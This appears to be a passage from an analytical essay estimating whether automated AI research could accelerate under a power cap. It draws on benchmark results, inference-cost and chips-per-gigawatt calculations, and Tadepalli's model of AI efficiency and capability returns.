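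Prime Intellect's next test, reported in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, is closer to research under a power cap. It gave each agent one server with eight H200 GPUs, no internet access and a baseline of 3,290 steps, and let the most promising runs continue for up to about nine days. The record claimed by people at that point was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and that record. It saved 280 steps in the first day and 284 in the following 7.7 days, so each further day on the same GPUs yielded much less. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

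After a day on identical hardware, Fable 5 had saved 280 steps and GPT-5.5 only 56. Prime Intellect found that the models had similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully, repeating borderline tests and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. This is some of the most direct evidence that a smarter researcher can get more out of a fixed amount of experiment compute. However, the results vary a lot from run to run, and each figure is the best of several attempts. The eight-GPU limit also applied only to the experiments, not to the machines running the models, whereas a power cap would cover both.

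Anthropic's training-code task shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. Claude's average speed-up on the task rose from threefold to 52-fold in under a year. According to Prime Intellect, the task runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. The 17-fold rise measures Claude's improvement at optimising this code. Anthropic was adding compute throughout the period, so the result is not evidence that Claude would have improved as quickly on fixed hardware.

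### Laboratories under export controls

US export rules have come closer than anything else to limiting the hardware of serious AI developers. From October 2022 they barred NVIDIA from selling its best chips to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek still released a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. It trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about one-eleventh of the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

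That ratio overstates the effect of scarcity. Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter on every token, while V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing trend. He was hardly neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was defending export controls.

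DeepSeek also had much more compute than the final run used. That run took 2,048 GPUs for about two months, and DeepSeek's published cost left out earlier research and test runs. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper-generation GPUs, including weaker versions made for China. If that is right, DeepSeek had about 24 times as many chips as the final run used. Export controls made hardware scarcer and more expensive for DeepSeek, but its supply still grew, so V3 is weak evidence about progress under a real cap.

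DeepSeek's methods came partly from companies with more hardware. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and did much of the early work on very large mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek improved on these designs and added its own, multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, notes that the most valuable methods in V3 work best at large scale. He expects export controls to slow the discovery of such methods without stopping progress.

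Chinese developers have also learned from the outputs of American models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Chinese developers remain close to the frontier. In Prime Intellect's test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, closed 52% of the gap to the human record, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. But if a power cap covered every leading developer, none of them could learn from a rival whose compute was still growing.

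### Separating algorithms from compute

Another way to estimate the role of software is to work out how much of past AI progress, made while hardware was growing, came from algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for METR's time horizon, a measure of task length.

One estimate of algorithmic progress uses two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, and ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Actual horizons had grown faster than compute alone would explain. Attributing the rest to algorithms gives progress equivalent to 3.5 times more compute each year. The confidence interval for that figure runs from about 2 to 37, and the calculation assumes that the two families are representative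 of other models.

Tadepalli uses this figure to calculate the share of horizon growth that came from software. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, and the logarithms of the two rates can be added:

*software share = ln 3.5 ÷ (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5) ≈ 46%*

The confidence interval is 31% to 71%. If compute stopped growing, time horizons would not necessarily keep growing at 46% of their old pace, which would mean doubling about every 15 months instead of every seven.

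Whitfill and colleagues would reject that conclusion, because in their model algorithms improve only through experiments. Software efficiency grows *r* times as fast as experiment compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rates of software efficiency and time horizons. If compute stops growing, both eventually stall. OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at almost the same rate, so if a fully renewed fleet's compute grew 40% a year under a power cap, horizons would double only about every two years.

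Their own forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that can complete a one-month task half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as their data weakly suggest, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

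This result depends mostly on the assumption that only experiment compute drives research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But they assume that the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, and automation could increase it far faster. METR also found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Either Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than its training compute, or research labour, including AI's, matters more than it does in the model.

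### Randomly assigned compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill have proposed a more direct test, which would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much software progress each team makes. Random assignment matters because companies with more compute also tend to have better researchers, and nobody can separate the two effects in ordinary data.

The main theories predict quite different slowdowns for a group of teams given a tenth of the compute, assuming progress is proportional to research effort. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute, the group should work about 4.6 times more slowly, and with Greenblatt's weight of 0.4, about 2.5 times. If researchers can't make up for missing compute at all, it should work ten times more slowly. Greenblatt's weight would also raise Ho and Whitfill's fixed-compute *r* for language models from 0.63 to 1.14, so the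 result could show whether the loop sustains itself.

The experiment would have to last long enough for teams to use up the ideas they brought with them, without access to new results from better-equipped groups. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with DeepSeek. It should also vary the number of researchers separately from the compute, since automation under a power cap would multiply researchers but not compute.

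AI agents make a small version of this trial feasible. An eight-day run on Prime Intellect's setup takes about 1,500 GPU-hours, so 100 such runs would use about 5% of the GPU-hours in DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The trial could compare agents with one, two or eight servers each, but it would cover only small models. Testing whether ideas carry over to the largest models takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies have.

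## How many AI researchers one gigawatt can run

Automation under a power cap would add researchers without adding chips, so the number it could add depends on how much electricity each one uses. The usual unit is the *researcher-equivalent*, the inference needed to do what one human researcher does in one working day. The count is

*researcher-equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day*

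A count of 1,000 means that the AI systems do 1,000 researcher-days of work every day. This takes fewer than 1,000 running copies, because a copy that works at human speed around the clock does three eight-hour days of work every 24 hours and so counts as three. The formula assumes that the AI can do the whole job. Today's systems can't, so for them the count covers only the tasks they can do.

### Starting from OpenAI's output

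Chan and colleagues divide the ten trillion tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the number of tokens in a researcher-day. They take the second number from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks first published in November 2024, on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researcher-equivalents. The 500,000 could be ten times too high or too low, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

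The method comes from Epoch AI, whose own estimate, from autumn 2025, is lower. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 GPUs and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run finished models. It assumed that the software achieved 5% to 30% of the chips' maximum speed and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On those assumptions, the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a similar result. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for other companies' software gives 20 trillion. Epoch settled on 19 trillion.

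Epoch found it harder to estimate how many tokens match a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equivalent to the work of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day, the output is equivalent to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch's central estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

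Epoch's chip counts can be converted to power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If GPUs get about 40% of a data centre's electricity, each H100 needs 1.75 kilowatts at the site, and 480,000 of them need about 840 megawatts. One gigawatt would run about 24 million researcher-equivalents on Chan and colleagues' numbers and 8 million on Epoch's. Both results are probably a little low, because some of OpenAI's chips were newer and did more computation per watt than an H100.

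An older method gives a much smaller number. It divides a company's compute by the compute of a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ operations a second. By this method, Epoch calculates that OpenAI could run about 100,000 workers, or 120,000 per gigawatt. But a language model doesn't necessarily need as many operations as a brain to write the same report.

### Starting from measured machines

The count can also start from what machines achieve in tests. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and finds how many agents a system can serve at once at a set speed. With the model DeepSeek V4-Pro and the slowest speed setting, NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 and 2,600 for the older H200. (NVIDIA's technical post gives the slowest setting as 30 tokens a second per agent, but Artificial Analysis and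 another NVIDIA post give 20.)

Artificial Analysis measures only the power that the GPUs and their memory draw, leaving out other processors, networking and cooling. A one-gigawatt site with 400 megawatts at its GPUs could therefore run about 25 million agents at once on GB300s. An agent that writes 20 tokens a second all day produces 1.7 million tokens, or about 3.5 researcher-days, so the site would run the equivalent of 85 million researchers. The true figure would be somewhat lower because agents stop writing while their tools run.

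The same calculation for the H200 gives 3.6 million, less than a sixth of the 24 million from Chan and colleagues' numbers. The H200 is the fairer comparison with OpenAI's 2025 fleet because it belongs to the same chip generation as the H100. Tuning may explain part of the shortfall, since NVIDIA configured the GB300 itself, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and expects that better software could improve its result.

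In the MLPerf Endpoints test of the larger model Kimi K3, described earlier, the GB300 system produced 0.037 tokens per joule and the Vera Rubin system 0.41. If a whole gigawatt went to such systems, with nothing left for cooling, they would run about 6 million and 71 million researcher-equivalents, respectively. So the GB300 supports either 85 million or 6 million researchers per gigawatt, depending on the test.

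### Why the results differ

DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, a little over half as many as Kimi K3, and its test required 20 tokens a second for each agent instead of 50. The amount of text each agent keeps in its context probably matters at least as much. The average AgentPerf request has about 27,000 input tokens. The Claude Code sessions in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* have a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request, or about 320 tokens read for each one written.

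The GPU keeps a cache of its intermediate results for input it has already processed, so it only has to read what is new. The share of input that comes from the cache greatly affects how much computing an agent needs. SemiAnalysis calculates that the median session could in theory reuse 99.2% of its input, which leaves two or three tokens to read for each one written. At 92.6%, the rate in its illustrative session, there are about 24. The GPU does roughly as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one. Reading is faster, because the GPU can process many input tokens at once and spends less time waiting for memory, but reading 24 extra tokens still takes a lot of GPU time. Epoch's estimate of operations per token leaves out this work.

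The cache also takes up memory. SemiAnalysis found that a server of B300 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation, had room for about 3.25 million tokens of context after loading Kimi K3, enough for 23 agents with 142,000 tokens each. When SemiAnalysis ran more than eight sessions at a time, the cache began to overflow. The share of input that came from the cache dropped below 10%, although 95% was possible in theory, and the server had to reprocess the same text repeatedly. Memory may therefore limit the number of AI researchers a gigawatt can run well before arithmetic capacity does.

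Adding more agents can also increase the compute each one needs. Agents often hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which appear in 44% of the AgentX sessions. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* explains that a sub-agent starts with nothing in the cache, so the GPU has to process its entire first request. A system that serves more sessions has to handle more of these uncached first requests, which often arrive in bursts.

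OpenAI's 2025 tokens came mostly from chat, but Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate AI companies' traffic. A tokens-per-gigawatt figure that was reasonable for chat is probably too high for AI researchers.

Published throughput figures can instead make the estimate too high. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* includes input tokens in total throughput, even those that come from the cache. Dividing that total by 500,000 output tokens per researcher-day would overstate the number of researchers a hundredfold or more.

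The table starts from 24 million researcher-equivalents per gigawatt and changes one assumption at a time. Where Epoch gives only a range, the starting value is the geometric midpoint. The speed rows apply the throughput loss measured in two separate tests.

| Assumption | From | To | Researcher-equivalents per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per researcher-day | 500,000 | 50,000 | 240 million |
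| Tokens per researcher-day | 500,000 | 5 million | 2.4 million |
| Operations per token (model size) | 245 billion | 100 billion | 58 million |
| Operations per token (model size) | 245 billion | 600 billion | 10 million |
| Utilisation | 12% | 30% | 58 million |
| Utilisation | 12% | 5% | 10 million |
| Share of site power that reaches GPUs | 40% | 60% | 36 million |
| Compute for reading new input | none | as much as for writing | 12 million |
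| Response speed, tokens a second | 12.5 | 67 | 13 million |
| Response speed, tokens a second | 25 | 260 | 0.8 million |
| Compute to run the model | as today | 100 times as much | 240,000 |

The effects of operations per token and tokens per researcher-day multiply, so one gigawatt would run about one million researcher-equivalents if the model used 600 billion operations per token and each researcher-equivalent needed 5 million tokens a day. Cooling and other overheads matter least, because 40% of the power already reaches the GPUs. Tokens per researcher-day matter far more. The models behind the 500,000 figure are two years old.

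### What an agent's day costs in 2026

Agents now use much more compute in a day than the RE-Bench figure implies. NVIDIA cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that one agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat request. Many of those tokens are probably input, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a count of output tokens. Spending is a better guide because it covers both input and output.

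At the $10 per million output tokens that Epoch used for GPT-5, 500,000 tokens cost $5. At OpenAI in August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That suggests an eight-hour agent day cost about $190. The true average is probably higher, because the heaviest users spend far more than the median. In Anthropic's trial of automated safety research, agents used $18,000 of compute over 800 hours, or $180 per eight hours, though that may include the cost of their experiments. At both companies, an agent day therefore cost nearly 40 times the $5 figure.

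These costs imply a workforce far smaller than 24 million. A Rubin GPU draws 3.2 kilowatts and costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, so a gigawatt of them costs about $27 million a day. If OpenAI's prices only covered the cost of its chips, a gigawatt would run about 140,000 agent-workdays a day. If its prices were four times that cost, a gigawatt would run about 560,000.

The comparison treats a day of an agent's running time as a day of a researcher's work, which is a serious weakness. Agents often finish a task much faster than a person would, and some of what they do is wasted. If an agent does a week of human work in a day, the 140,000 becomes 700,000. Newer models may also cost more per token because of higher profit margins rather than higher power use. Still, these costs come from real research, whereas the 500,000 tokens come from short benchmark tasks. For current agents, several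 hundred thousand to a few million researcher-equivalents per gigawatt seems more likely than 24 million.

Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once. If they ran around the clock, they would do 90,000 agent-workdays a day, less than half a percent of the 20 million that Chan and colleagues calculate for OpenAI. Most of the difference is probably due to factors other than electricity. Anthropic also has to serve customers and train models, and its staff can assign useful work to only so many agents and check only so many results.

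Estimates of the power those 30,000 agents need differ by a factor of hundreds. They would need little more than one megawatt at the site if they ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on GB300s at 20 tokens a second. At a price of $190 per agent for every eight hours, or $570 a day running nonstop, they would need about 160 megawatts if prices are four times cost and about 640 megawatts if prices only cover cost. Knowing how much power Anthropic's agents draw would narrow the estimates more than another benchmark would.

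### Many slow researchers or a few fast ones

At 20 tokens a second, an agent takes about seven hours to write 500,000 tokens, so it works at roughly the pace of a person. At 260 tokens a second it takes about half an hour. Under a power cap, a company that runs its agents faster gets fewer tokens in total.

At low speeds, running agents faster reduces a rack's total output modestly. In the DeepSeek R1 tests in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, a rack of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs produces about 1.18 million tokens a second when each user must get at least 12.5 tokens a second, and 650,000 when the minimum is about 67. The agents are more than five times as fast, and the rack loses less than half its output. A GB300 rack also loses about half. Output falls much more sharply at higher speeds, as in the SemiAnalysis test where going from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut it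 thirtyfold.

Which speed is better depends on λ, the exponent in the growth equation that measures how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a thousand copies make progress about 32 times as fast as one copy. One copy that thinks 32 times as fast would match them, provided that everything else it needs speeds up too. GPUs can trade copies for speed only up to a point. The fastest result that SemiAnalysis has recorded for the open model GLM-5 is 494 tokens a second, about 25 times the slowest AgentPerf speed, and it takes an eight-GPU server that serves one request at a time.

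The same rule can compare the speeds in the tests. Slowing agents from 260 to 25 tokens a second produces 30 times as many tokens in total, enough for about 300 times as many agents. With λ at 0.5, these agents do the work of about 17 times as many researchers, but each works a tenth as fast, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast. Slowing agents from 67 to 12.5 tokens a second on Vera Rubin allows only about ten times as many. They do the work of about three times as many researchers, but each works less than a fifth as fast, so progress slows. The best speed for a company with λ at 0.5 would lie somewhere in between. In both cases, slow agents make faster progress if λ is close to 1, and fast agents do at least as well if λ is 0.4 or less.

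Waiting for experiments favours slower agents. If a researcher spends half its time waiting for results, writing ten times as fast makes its work only about 1.8 times as fast. A company could also run a few fast agents on work that has to happen in sequence and many slow ones on work that splits easily. SemiAnalysis says GPU operators can move capacity between fast and slow service with a software change, so the company wouldn't have to settle the mix when it bought the chips.

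### If the first automated researcher is expensive

All these counts depend on how much compute it takes to run a model that can replace a researcher, and no such model exists yet. Chan and colleagues assume it will take about as much as current systems do. It could take far more if the model is much larger, thinks for much longer before each step, or makes many attempts at the same problem and keeps the best one.

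Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies together employ on the order of 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers. If a gigawatt runs 24 million researcher-equivalents, a model could use 2,400 times as much power per researcher as today's, and a gigawatt would still run 10,000 AI researchers. If a gigawatt runs the 140,000 implied by OpenAI's spending, the model could use only 14 times as much. A company also wouldn't give the whole gigawatt to its AI researchers. If they got a third of the power, these multiples would fall to about 800 and less than 5.

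If a model cost 100 times as much as current agents, each eight-hour day would cost about $19,000, far more than even OpenAI's heavy users spend now. With a third of a gigawatt, the company could run about 500 to 1,900 such agent-workdays a day, depending on its profit margin. Research would be automated in the sense that a machine could do every part of the job, but people would still do most of the work, and the software loop would be slow to start.

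## Why automated researchers need efficiency gains as well as new abilities

Under a power cap, a company can run more AI researchers only if each one uses less electricity. A model that learns to choose experiments as well as write code can take over more of the job, but it still needs the same chips to run. Better inference efficiency lets the company run more copies, and Chan and colleagues point out that it increases the size of the automated workforce more directly than training efficiency does.

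Forecasts of the software loop have often merged efficiency gains with new abilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, assumes that research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers. Tadepalli, of the policy research organisation GovAI, objects that under this assumption enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, keeps the two gains separate.

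### Research as a set of tasks

The model divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, while AI can do only a share, α (alpha), which Tadepalli calls *capability*. *Efficiency*, ν (nu), is the amount of work AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. If a company has *L* human researchers and devotes compute *Z* to running AI researchers, its AI workforce in researcher-equivalents is

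*X = ν × Z*

Tadepalli holds *L* and *Z* fixed, so the AI workforce can grow only through ν.

The tasks are complements, which means extra work on one can't fully make up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. When σ is 0, the company needs every task in fixed proportions, and when it is above 1, some tasks can largely replace others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation.

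However well the company assigns its people and compute, two limits apply to its research capacity:

*total workforce: L + X*

*human limit: L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))*

The human limit is the most research the company could do with unlimited AI labour. It exists because people would still have to do the tasks AI can't. With σ at 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises this limit about sixfold.

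Applying Tadepalli's full formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers gives these results:

| Case | Tasks AI can do | AI workforce | Research capacity, in human researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50% | 10,000 | 4,300 |
| AI 100 times as efficient | 50% | 1 million | 5,800 |
| AI learns most other tasks | 99% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Both | 99% | 1 million | 959,000 |

A hundredfold gain in efficiency adds only about a third to research capacity, because people still have to do half the tasks and the human limit is 5,900. Economists call this a Baumol effect. When part of an essential process becomes much more productive, the rest limits how fast the whole process can go.

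New abilities alone fail because they spread the same 10,000 AI workers over almost twice as many tasks. Once AI can do 99% of tasks, there are so few AI workers per task that the company does best to send some people back to work alongside them. Capacity then equals the total workforce of 11,000, so learning the last 1% of tasks would add nothing.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli uses the growth equation from earlier, with research capacity *R* as the research effort:

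*growth rate of software ∝ R^λ ÷ A^β*

Suppose each 1% improvement in software, *A*, raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ% (mu). As *A* grows, the AI workforce then rises as *A*^η and the human limit as *A*^(μ/(1−σ)). Research capacity eventually grows at the slower of these two rates. Progress accelerates only if that rate, multiplied by λ, exceeds β, so both of the following have to be above 1:

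*efficiency returns = λη ÷ β*

*capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1−σ)β)*

Efficiency returns are the *r* of the earlier models, applied to the compute needed to run AI. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because a research population of fixed size can't sustain exponential progress and, on fixed compute, the AI population can grow only if each AI takes less compute to run.

In this model, AI never learns every task, although the share of tasks that only humans can do can get arbitrarily close to zero. Full automation would remove the human limit, leaving only the limit set by the total workforce, so the efficiency condition would still apply.

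### Estimating the returns

Like *r*, each return is a ratio of growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.92) and that the number of staff at leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that price falls 3.2-fold a year, a log rate of 1.17. Training efficiency for language models (0.99) and for image recognition (0.92) each get a sixth of the weight. The last sixth goes to training gains that would have worked at any scale, which come to 0.09 a year. If we used only that last estimate, efficiency returns would be about 0.1.

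To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then estimates how much research work lies in long tasks from the times that skilled people took on 96 METR tasks. These times suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

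To allow for uncertainty, he drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, and every draw assumes that the model is right.

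He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker condition, as it is in 80% of draws. The capability condition is met and the efficiency condition fails in 37% of draws, while the reverse happens in only 7%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. At baseline, the efficiency condition would fail if progress slowed from 2.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year, and nobody can measure efficiency that precisely.

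The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. Tadepalli's curve for long tasks is based on 15 tasks of more than four hours, none with a measured length above 18.5 hours. The best models already have horizons of at least 16 hours, so estimating how much work is left for people now requires extending the curve beyond the data. At the low end of his range, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. They also fall to about 1.4 if σ is 0, and to about 0.5 if both are true.

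### What falling prices reveal

Companies rarely publish how much compute their models use per task, so most evidence on efficiency comes from prices. In *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 Epoch AI report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. They found the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens it used. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article about the report on Pplware, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to reach one score on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

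If the whole 13-fold fall came from software that needed less compute, efficiency returns would be about 3, and the condition would hold easily. But a price has several parts:

*price of a task = operations per task × cost per operation × markup*

Only operations per task count towards ν. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate them by comparing all models with open ones. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its markup low.

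| Annual fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Prices differ widely between the two tests, but both show a software gain of about threefold a year. These figures cover only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. Among all open models, the hardware-adjusted price on GPQA Diamond didn't fall. The narrower group is the better guide to a power-capped company, which would have a strong incentive to run its most efficient model.

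Markups probably explain part of Epoch's larger figure too. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs fall about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, but 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but do not test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Developers may also train models for well-known tests, in which case the price of useful work falls more slowly than the price of a given test score.

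*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model ability and estimated that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 1.7-fold a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The data didn't establish that the price per completed task fell. Both results can be right, because Epoch's method assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, and real customers don't.

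Prices can also change without any change in the compute used. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash at an introductory price that will double on 1 January, according to Forkast. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price US businesses paid per token fell 41% between March and September, but in the last month of that period the share of their usage on frontier models fell from 53% to 45%, so some of the saving came from choosing cheaper models.

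Two further problems matter especially under a power cap. First, a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model by using more in training, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which would come out of the same power budget. Second, because chips cost far more than electricity, prices can fall when chips get cheaper, even if the chips use as much energy as before.

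### The cost of the newest abilities

Old abilities get cheaper, but the best available performance gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending per question. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and coding tests.

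In Tadepalli's model, AI is equally efficient at every task it can do, including those it has only just learned. In practice, the newest tasks probably need the most compute, so a company that automates them might have to divert much of its compute from AI workers that need less.

Epoch AI argues that inference costs could be a temporary burden, because the cost of reaching a given ability falls so quickly. If a new task at first takes ten times as much compute as an established one, a 13-fold annual fall would remove the difference in about 11 months. At Gundlach and colleagues' threefold rate, it would take about two years, which is a long time in a takeoff expected to last months.

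### Quality, quantity and other uses of compute

Tadepalli rejects the idea that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, but his model still lets quantity replace quality within each task. It treats an AI that does a task brilliantly the same as one that does it adequately with fewer resources. This is reasonable for fixing bugs, since ten adequate programmers can fix ten times as many as one, but much less so for choosing a research direction, since many mediocre choices don't add up to a good one. The model therefore can't represent an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person.

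The efficiency estimate is probably too low because the price of a fixed score reflects only cheaper work, while Tadepalli's scheme counts any improvement on a task AI can already do as efficiency. Under a power cap, better work could matter as much as cheaper work, since the stronger models in Prime Intellect's test got far more out of the same experiment hardware.

The model's treatment of compute errs in the opposite direction. *Z* includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves out the compute used for experiments and for the training runs that give models new abilities. Setting aside a constant share of compute for these uses would slow progress but wouldn't change either condition. If that share has to grow over time, *Z* shrinks, and efficiency has to improve faster to make up for it. Tadepalli also says that his data cover different periods, with staff growth measured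 mostly since late 2022 and inference prices only from April 2024 to November 2025.

### How computation per watt changes the condition

Neither condition depends on the size of *Z*. A company that runs its AI researchers on 100 megawatts faces the same thresholds as one that uses a gigawatt, although it starts with a smaller workforce and progresses more slowly. Growth in *Z* does matter, and under a power cap most of that growth would come from chips that do more computation per watt.

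Research input has grown by about 0.86 a year in natural logs, and it has to keep growing at that rate for software progress to continue at its recent pace. On fixed hardware, once AI does nearly all the research, efficiency has to provide all of that growth. If chips add 40% a year, or 0.34 in logs, efficiency has to provide only 0.52, or a 1.7-fold improvement a year. The efficiency returns needed to keep up the pace then fall from 1 to about 0.6. Roughly nine in ten of the values in Tadepalli's ranges would meet this lower threshold, compared with 56% for the original threshold of 1.

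Returns between 0.6 and 1 still wouldn't produce an explosion. Progress would speed up for a while and then settle at a steady rate, with the AI workforce growing at

*growth of Z ÷ (1 − efficiency returns)*

If returns are 0.8 and chips improve 40% a year, the AI workforce would eventually grow more than fivefold a year, and software would improve at about twice its recent pace.

A company whose chips are mostly new wouldn't get this help right away. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, compute grows 8% in the first year, which would lower the threshold only to about 0.9. Better chips also can't raise the human limit, so if people still do essential tasks, the extra AI researchers would have to wait for them.

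## Whether experiments become the bottleneck

The extra AI researchers might also have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli thinks experiments and research labour could be strong complements, in which case adding researchers would help little without more experiments. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model will help. They usually have to train one model with the change and one without it, and small tests can mislead them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

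Suppose a company under a power cap splits a gigawatt evenly between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Each AI researcher gets as much power for its experiments as it takes to run. At OpenAI's prices, an agent's eight-hour day costs about $190, enough to own and run two Rubin GPUs around the clock. Those GPUs draw about 7 kilowatts together. If the prices are four times the cost of the chips, each agent uses less than 2 kilowatts. A thousand human researchers sharing the same half-gigawatt for experiments would have 500 kilowatts each.

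### A ceiling on the pace

How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this with a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*pace of software progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

*K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today. Davidson assumes that the two have equal weights. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). This σ describes substitution between labour and compute, whereas Tadepalli's described substitution between different research tasks.

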